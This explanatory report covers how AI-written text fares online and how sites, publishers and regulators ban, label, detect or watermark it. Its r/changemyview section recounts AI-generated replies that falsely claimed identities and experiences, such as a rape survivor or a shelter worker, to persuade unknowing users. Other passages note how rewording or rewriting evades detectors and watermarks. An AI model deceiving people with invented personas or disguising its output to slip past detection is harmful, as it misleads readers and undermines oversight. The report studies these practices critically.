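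*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares informational forums such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport with hobby forums such as r/knitting. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational forums, but AI-written comments rose no faster there. If AI answers won votes easily, those comments might be expected to rise faster in forums where people ask for facts. The comparison would miss an equal rise in both groups.

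Detectors are also unreliable on comments. Ibrahim and Zaki had four models answer real Reddit posts and found that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's replies. For the other three models, it scored an AI reply as more machine-like than a human one between 55% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. La Cava and colleagues' comments were longer, which made them easier to judge, but their human group probably still contains some AI text, so their result is best read as comparing the most machine-like comments with everything else.

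### Who uses AI, and for which posts

Average scores can mislead in either direction, because the people who use AI differ from those who don't. Suppose that weak writers average 10 upvotes a post and strong writers 50, that each group writes 100 posts, and that AI adds 10% to anyone's score. If the weak writers use AI for 60 of their posts and the strong writers for 10, then

AI posts average (60 × 11 + 10 × 55) / 70 ≈ 17 upvotes,

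human posts average (40 × 10 + 90 × 50) / 130 ≈ 38 upvotes.

La Cava and colleagues matched comments by forum and month but not by author or topic, which they name as a limitation. AI posts could therefore seem to suffer a heavy penalty even if AI had helped everyone who used it.

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, compared LinkedIn posts by the same person to control for differences between authors. They scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with Pangram's EditLens, which rates from 0 to 1 how heavily AI has written or edited a text. Among the 106,968 authors with at least two posts, a post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's others received 1.5% more reactions and comments in total, a small gain.

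Ten features of the posts, including length, links and requests to comment, accounted for 92% of the association between AI use and higher engagement. AI-assisted posts were longer and less likely to contain a link. A post twice as long as the same author's other posts received 24% more engagement, while a post with a link received 17% less. Once the researchers adjusted for all ten features, AI use no longer predicted total engagement, though it still predicted slightly more comments.

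Wu and colleagues also followed authors over time. Those whose AI use rose between the first and second half of their posting history got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often, while those whose AI use fell got 6.4% less engagement per post. This comparison rules out the simplest version of the weak-writer problem, but authors still choose when to use AI. They might save it for the posts that matter most, or start using it as they become more ambitious about LinkedIn in general.

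In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers by default trusted unlabelled AI-altered posts no less than human-written ones. More detailed prompts made the posts seem more trustworthy but also made them easier to recognise as AI.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

One case of unnoticed AI text comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-generated replies there. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model guessed from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model trained on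 comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay averaging about 15 minutes.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
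| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Other users' comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The accounts also gathered more than 10,000 karma. The draft gives no human karma figure for comparison, but measured by deltas alone, the personalised replies matched the top 1% of regular commenters. The advantage remained when the researchers checked for speed of reply. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had since deleted the rest, and nobody knows whether the replies did as well on the deleted posts.

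Much of what the accounts wrote about themselves was untrue. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model can't have.

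According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit, however, shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The bans may have had more to do with how the accounts behaved than with the text they posted.

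The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members on 26 April. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post that he felt violated. He had joined because the forum seemed "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit removed the accounts and their comments.

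The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first declined to stop publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. The researchers initially defended the study as the only realistic way to learn how people respond when they don't know they are dealing with AI. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they later apologised, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data.

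The same comments therefore earned praise while people thought a human had written them, and outrage once they learned otherwise. Members were also angry about the invented identities, the profiling and the lack of consent, so their reaction doesn't cleanly measure the penalty for disclosing AI authorship. Readers who commented under the Retraction Watch article disagreed about whether authorship alone should matter. One argued that any effect came from the words and not their source, especially among pseudonymous users. Another replied that they could change their mind online only if they felt they were talking to a person, and that a web full of AI comments would make them impossible to persuade.

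### Books that reviewers accuse

Suspicion of AI authorship is easiest to see in reviews, where readers explain themselves unprompted. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 38 of these reviews (4.4%), the reader accused the book of being AI-generated. The accusations were concentrated among books about generative AI, where they appeared in 13 of 37 critical reviews. In the other seven categories, the share ranged from under 1% for American history to 5.7% for gardening.

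Four reviews of two gardening titles cited concrete evidence, either an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures with the odd details that image generators leave behind. Across all categories, though, reviewers mostly relied on weaker signs. Of the 36 accusations that could be sorted by their main evidence, eight rested on prose style, seven rested on shallow content and seven cited no evidence. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

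A book's subject affects whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also alleged AI authorship, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. Some of this gap may be justified, since the categories may differ in how much AI text they contain. Self-published books also attracted more suspicion, and self-publishers have no editor who might object to AI text.

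Of the reviews that accused a book of AI authorship, 68% gave one star, compared with 50% of the other critical reviews. But readers who already disliked a book may use "AI-generated" as an insult. The accusations seem to have little effect on a book's overall standing. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings, although nine of its 18 most prominent critical reviews accused it of AI authorship. Across the sample, accused books had a slightly better median bestseller rank than the others (5.5 against 7.0), but the difference was not significant.

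The sample contains only bestsellers, so it leaves out any books that missed the lists because readers suspected AI use. Dibia also describes a sales study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, which covers 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction. Books with substantial AI text, none of which disclosed it, reached commercial scale and took top positions from books without AI text.

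### Labelled content

The strongest field evidence on disclosure concerns money instead of votes. Kickstarter, a site where people pledge money to creative projects, has required creators since August 2023 to explain how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with all others, before and after the rule:

effect = (change for AI projects) − (change for other projects).

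Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected the whole site. By this measure, the rule cut the money that AI projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. The fall was larger for projects that used more AI or had very upbeat disclosures, and smaller when the disclosure was detailed and sounded sincere. The method can't separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that turned backers against AI projects in particular at the same time. The disclosures also concern products people invest in, which often have little to do with the text on the page.

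Studies of how AI labels affect engagement on social media have had mixed results, and they mostly concern images and video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. But creators had added almost all the labels themselves, and they may differ from those who don't disclose AI use. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement fell for labelled content, and Wu and colleagues cite another on TikTok. However, Wang and Liang cite research on short videos in which disclosure could make viewers more willing to engage if they thought the AI was capable.

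Good field studies of how an AI label changes a text post's karma are hard to find. China's mandatory labels for AI content should allow a before-and-after comparison like the one on Kickstarter, but evidence on votes in China is just as scarce. A researcher could also use LessWrong's marked blocks to compare the karma of the same author's posts with and without a block, though authors would still have chosen which posts to write with AI.

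### Why votes are a poor measure of accuracy

High scores for AI text don't show that it is accurate. A reader can vote within seconds of reading a comment, while the fact-checkers in the web-wide study were told to spend at least a minute or two on each claim. Most votes therefore come before anyone has checked the comment, and depend on qualities that are noticeable in a quick reading, such as fluency, confidence and length. Forums usually show high-scoring comments first, so early votes bring more readers and more votes. This can help AI replies, because a model can produce a polished reply before a careful person has finished looking up the answer.

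A simple model shows how much checking it would take to correct this. Suppose that *N* people read a comment and a fraction *c* of them check it. A fraction *v* of the checkers then vote, up if the comment is right and down if it is wrong. Among the people who don't check, a fraction *f* upvote a fluent comment and a smaller fraction *g* upvote a clumsy one. Then

score of a fluent but wrong comment = *N* × [(1 − *c*) × *f* − *c* × *v*],

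score of a clumsy but right comment = *N* × [(1 − *c*) × *g* + *c* × *v*].

The wrong comment scores higher whenever

*c* < (*f* − *g*) / (*f* − *g* + 2*v*).

If *f* is 10%, *g* is 4% and *v* is 50%, the wrong comment wins unless more than about one reader in 18 checks. These figures are invented, but few forums are likely to have that many checkers, and checking doesn't always work. The programmers who compared Stack Overflow answers with ChatGPT's could run the code and search the web, but still missed many of ChatGPT's errors.

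Links make claims easier to check, but LinkedIn posts with links tended to get less engagement, and AI-assisted posts had fewer links. Readers can't check some claims at all, such as a pseudonymous r/changemyview commenter's claim to have worked at a domestic violence shelter, so *c* is practically zero for such claims.

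## What happens when sites ban AI text or require disclosure

Authors who follow a rule requiring them to disclose AI use accept a penalty they could avoid by keeping quiet. As with trust, disclosure saves karma on average only if the penalty for the label is smaller than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If authors lose 15 karma for the label and 60 for getting caught, disclosure is better for them only on a site that catches more than one in four of those who hide AI use. On a site that catches one in ten, authors who hide it lose an average of 6 karma, compared with 15 for disclosing.

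Authors can also write the post themselves. If they would give up 20 karma to avoid the extra work, their best option depends on how much karma the label would lose them and how likely they are to get caught without it.

| Cost of the label | Site catches 10% | Site catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 karma | Hide AI use (6) | Disclose (15) |
| 30 karma | Hide AI use (6) | Write by hand (20) |

A heavier penalty on labelled posts has no effect on these authors where detection is weak, because they were hiding their AI use anyway. Where detection is strong, the penalty pushes them to write by hand, which may be what the site wants. A site could make up for weak detection with a harsher sanction for undisclosed AI use, since a loss of more than 150 karma would make disclosure the better choice even at a 10% chance of detection. But people whose own writing looks like AI text would sometimes lose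 the 150 karma too.

Some authors disclose AI use even when readers penalize them for it. If a forum has 1,000 posts, 100 of them AI-generated, and 20 of those 100 are honestly labelled, readers who skip labelled posts will still see the other 80. An unlabelled post then has about an 8% chance of being AI-generated, only slightly less than the 10% on a forum with no labels. The penalty falls on the most scrupulous users, and some of them will stop disclosing once they notice that others avoid it by not disclosing.

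### Automatic labels

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), tried self-disclosure in 2026 and gave it up within months. The first version of its rules, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), required posts substantially written by a model to carry a note at the top. Moderators then saw some people add unnecessary disclosures when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others published low-effort AI posts with a note claiming that they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it.

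The simple model explains both problems. An author who isn't sure where the line is may disclose harmless AI use to be safe, and one commenter thought the forum's warning box was scaring people into doing this. A careless author does better with a misleading note than with honesty or silence, because the note reduces the harm the label does to the author and makes moderators less likely to look further. The moderators gave no counts of either problem.

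Since 3 July 2026, the forum has run every new post through Pangram and added any AI label itself. Depending on its score, a post gets either no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had already been using Pangram privately to settle cases and had found it remarkably accurate. They set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label, and authors can ask them to review a label they disagree with. Comments and short "quick takes" are not labelled, though the moderators would still like people to disclose AI use in them.

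Automatic labelling largely takes the decision to disclose away from authors, who can now avoid the penalty only by using less AI or disguising it. The forum makes disguise a little easier, because authors can save a draft and see within seconds which label it will get. This spares them a surprise on publication, but also lets them reword an AI-generated draft until the label disappears.

One commenter worried that authors would avoid useful AI help to escape the label, even if their posts got worse. A moderator replied that slightly discouraging the use of AI for final drafting had been part of his reasoning, and that he expected few posts to suffer. So the label is meant to carry some penalty. When authors had to disclose AI use themselves, that penalty gave them a reason to lie, which is a good argument for assigning the label automatically.

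LessWrong still relies on authors to put AI text in marked blocks, but a detector also automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators lowered the threshold and extended the check from newcomers to established users. Neel Nanda, the researcher who objected to labelling his dictated posts, wrote that he would have either broken the rule or published them on a personal blog. A moderator then reported that all four posts he had linked scored zero on the site's detector. Nanda could have left his methods undisclosed with almost no risk of detection, and the question came up only because he was open about them.

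Another commenter suggested labelling the human-written sections instead, since the stigma of using AI discourages people from reporting it. Such a label would reward disclosure, but it would reward false claims of human authorship just as much, so the site would still need its detector.

### Alerts that lead to a check

New Wikipedia editors in Wiki Education's program were likely to be caught if they used AI text, but the penalty was mild. From autumn 2025, the organization's software ran participants' edits through the AI detector Pangram almost immediately, including edits to sandboxes, the practice pages where people draft text. Participants whose text Pangram flagged got an automatic email, and staff removed flagged text from live articles if nobody else had.

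According to Wiki Education, the system raised 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, of which 314 concerned live articles. Most of the rest came from early exercises, such as evaluating an article or listing sources, when a warning has little consequence for the student. Some were false alarms, because Pangram was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines. The organisation turned off the emails for those exercises and began sending the detector only plain prose.

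Of the 6,357 new editors Wiki Education supported that autumn, only 5% triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the roughly 25% it had expected from the earlier trend. If that forecast was right, the programme kept AI text by roughly 1,300 people out of Wikipedia. But the forecast is the weakest part of this estimate, because there was no comparable group of students who received no warnings. Wiki Education also measured the warning emails' success with the same detector that triggers them, so a student who learned to disguise AI text would count as one who had stopped using it. It has since reported that the flagged share of students' contributions, most of it in drafts, peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10%.

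Wiki Education lets flagged text return to Wikipedia if the participant confirms every claim by quoting the source passage that supports it. Staff therefore don't have to prove who wrote the text, which matters because many students in 2025 swore they had written the flagged text themselves. Many instructors who then tried to verify the work concluded that chatbots couldn't produce text that Wikipedia's sources would support.

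This procedure also changes authors' incentives. If the detector wrongly flags an author, they lose some time but can clear the text by producing the sources. An author who used AI and checked every claim has little to fear from a flag, and so has little reason to disguise the text. Authors whose sources don't support their claims lose the most.

In an end-of-term survey, 87% of instructors who had received alerts called them somewhat or very useful. But Wiki Education has paid staff, its students have a grade at stake, and it can contact a professor about each of them. The volunteers who look after the rest of Wikipedia usually know an editor only by username.

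### Deleting articles on Wikipedia

Removing an article from English Wikipedia normally takes a seven-day discussion, though a model can write one in about a minute. In August 2025, the site's editors extended its fast deletion procedure, which already covered vandalism and plain advertising, to obviously machine-generated articles that nobody had reviewed. Administrators can now delete these articles without the discussion if they meet certain criteria, according to heise online.

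The fast route suits only blatant cases, and most of the text Wiki Education removed was not blatant. When articles were flagged, its staff moved recent work back to sandboxes, cut articles on worthwhile subjects down to a few verifiable sentences, and proposed others for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of those proposals, even though Wiki Education considered the articles wholly fabricated.

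Under the March 2026 ban, a suspicious style isn't enough for sanctions. An editor who generates a paragraph and verifies every sentence breaks the ban but is unlikely to get caught. Pasting in unsupported claims gives other editors the evidence they need, so in practice the ban will mostly affect unverifiable text. Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, told Adair that she liked the new guideline because it was simple and clear. David Lovett, who writes about Wikipedia, thought it wasn't strict enough.

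### Search engines and publishing platforms

Google judges AI text by why a publisher made a page and how useful it is to readers. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced the term "scaled content abuse" for generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". The earlier policy covered only automatically generated content, so publishers could dispute whether it applied to pages that people and software had made together. In its current guidance on generative AI, Google says the technology is useful for researching a topic and adding structure to original work, but warns that producing many pages "without adding value for users" may break the spam policy.

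Sites that break Google's spam policies can lose visitors. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reported in May 2026 that these sites could rank lower or disappear from search results, and that Google finds them with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers. The policies now also cover attempts to influence the AI-written answers in Google's search results.

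Graphite found that most AI-written articles don't appear in Google, which is consistent with this policy but doesn't show that the policy is the reason. Much AI text is on sites that few others link to, and their pages would probably rank poorly whoever wrote them. The policy also doesn't clearly apply to the article about Tasmania's hot springs, a single false page on a real business's site, because Google's rule concerns quantity and purpose, and a false statement isn't enough to break it.

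Publishing platforms have tried other ways to change authors' incentives. In September 2023, Amazon began requiring people who self-published through its Kindle service to tell the company if text, images or translations were AI-generated, but not if AI had only helped with editing. Amazon didn't pass the answers on to shoppers, so authors had little to lose with readers by answering honestly. Medium, a blogging platform, announced in 2024 that writers could no longer put AI-generated stories behind its paywall, even if they disclosed the AI use. This makes mass-produced text less profitable, but Medium still has to recognise AI-generated stories to enforce the rule.

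### The European Union's rules

*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a "grand bargain" between regulators and AI developers, who remain more or less free to make general-purpose tools if they help people recognise the output. The European Union's version is Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It places one duty on companies that provide AI systems and another on those who publish the output.

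The EU AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health, the environment or consumer safety. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule applies only to professional use, so someone who posts AI text on a forum as a hobby is exempt. Text from before August 2026 needs no label. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

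A publisher doesn't need to label AI text if a person has reviewed it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

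| Text | Label required? |
|---|---|
| AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, with no editorial check | Yes |
| The same summary after an editor has checked its substance and taken responsibility | No |
| AI-generated book on climate change that nobody reviewed | Yes |
| AI translation of a human-written article, after human review | No |
| AI-generated fantasy novel | No |
| Product description with no claims about matters such as health or safety | No |

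The Tasmanian article would probably need no label under these rules because it was promotional text, but a newspaper would have to label an AI draft with a false Medicaid figure that it published without reading.

The exception treats accuracy as the main concern, since a publisher can omit the label once an editor has checked the article. It doesn't help readers who want to know whether a person wrote an article, because even a fully AI-generated one can appear without a label. It also gives publishers a reason to claim reviews that never took place. Readers can look up who is responsible for an article, but they can't see how carefully that person read the draft.

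Where European law requires a label, readers must be able to notice it without special tools or extra steps, so the click-through labels that Trusting News considered a possible "happy medium" would probably not be enough on their own.

### Watermarks

Article 50 also requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it, which should raise the chance of catching undisclosed AI text. The duty began in August 2026 for new systems. It began on 2 December for older ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how the company is complying.

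A model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number settles the choice. A watermarking system settles it with a secret key and the few words that come before. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can test whether the choices in a text match it. In a simplified version, suppose that human text matches the key half of the time by luck and watermarked text matches it 60% of the time. After *n* choices, the watermarked text is ahead of chance by

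0.1 × *n* / (0.5 × √*n*) = 0.2 × √*n* standard deviations.

Its lead is one standard deviation with 25 choices, which luck alone often produces, but four with 400, which luck almost never produces.

A watermark therefore works badly on short comments. It is also fainter in factual passages, where errors matter most, because often only one word is right. Light editing probably leaves a watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's key can't identify text from another company's model, so a site would need a separate check for each developer.

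A watermark shows only that a model was probably involved. It can't be used to tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Translations carry a full watermark because the model chooses every word, so a site that treated a watermark as proof of AI authorship would penalise people who write in their own language and have a model translate it.

### China's rules

China's rules are broader. The government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio and video, with no exception for text that a person has reviewed. AI services must add hidden labels to a file's metadata, and in many cases visible labels too. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or falsify a label.

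Platforms must also check content themselves. If a file contains a hidden label, the platform must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares AI use, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform detects signs of AI, the notice says that it suspects AI. Because the wording reflects the strength of the evidence, it is fairer than a single label to people whom a detector wrongly flags, though a "suspected" notice could still make readers trust a human writer less.

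Plain text is the hardest case for this system, because copying a paragraph into a web form leaves out the file's hidden label. Some companies attach a visible notice to the text itself. A summary on the page of Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), which is marked as AI-generated, reports that text copied from Qingyan, the chatbot of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, comes with a disclaimer. A user can still delete the disclaimer before posting, so the platform often has to rely on its detector. The summary also lists large platforms, including the video app Douyin, that had introduced labels or detection tools by the time the rules took effect.

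### The costs of banning, labelling and checking

For a rough comparison, suppose that a site receives 1,000 articles, 100 of them AI-generated, and that 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones contain an error, as in the newspaper audit. About 86 articles would then be faulty, 41 by AI and 45 by people. A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would flag 99 articles, about 37 of them faulty. Suppose also that anyone who checks an article finds every error in it.

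| What the site does | Articles to check | Faulty articles removed or corrected | Effect on sound articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes flagged articles | 0 | 37 | Loses 62 |
| Labels flagged articles | 0 | 0 | 62 carry a label |
| Checks flagged articles | 99 | 37 | None |
| Checks every article | 1,000 | 86 | None |

A ban takes little work to run if the site trusts its detector, but it deletes 62 sound articles to remove 37 faulty ones. Readers who want human authorship lose little, because 53 of the sound articles are AI-generated and they would miss only the nine human-written ones that the detector got wrong. For readers who care about accuracy, the ban does more harm than good unless checking the articles takes more work than they are worth. That can happen on a site run by volunteers, where submissions arrive faster than anyone can read them.

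Labels leave the decision to readers, which suits a site whose members disagree. Readers who want human writing can skip the 99 labelled articles, and the rest can still read them. But labels don't correct errors, and the 62 sound articles that carry one will suffer some penalty. Automatic labels also make the detector's mistakes public, while self-disclosure misses authors who choose not to disclose their AI use.

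Checking articles for errors is the most direct way to improve accuracy. People who doubt that AI has made the web less accurate also have reason to prefer it, because reviewers can apply the same standard to every article, and in this example people wrote more of the faulty articles than AI did. Checking every article takes a lot of work, but checking only those a detector flags takes a tenth of the effort and finds more than two-fifths of the faulty ones.

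A check of this kind can establish whether a source supports a sentence, but not whether a person meant it. It also works only on verifiable claims. Encyclopedia articles contain many of these, but a Hacker News comment may contain only an opinion, and on r/changemyview the claim that most needed checking was often the commenter's account of their own life.
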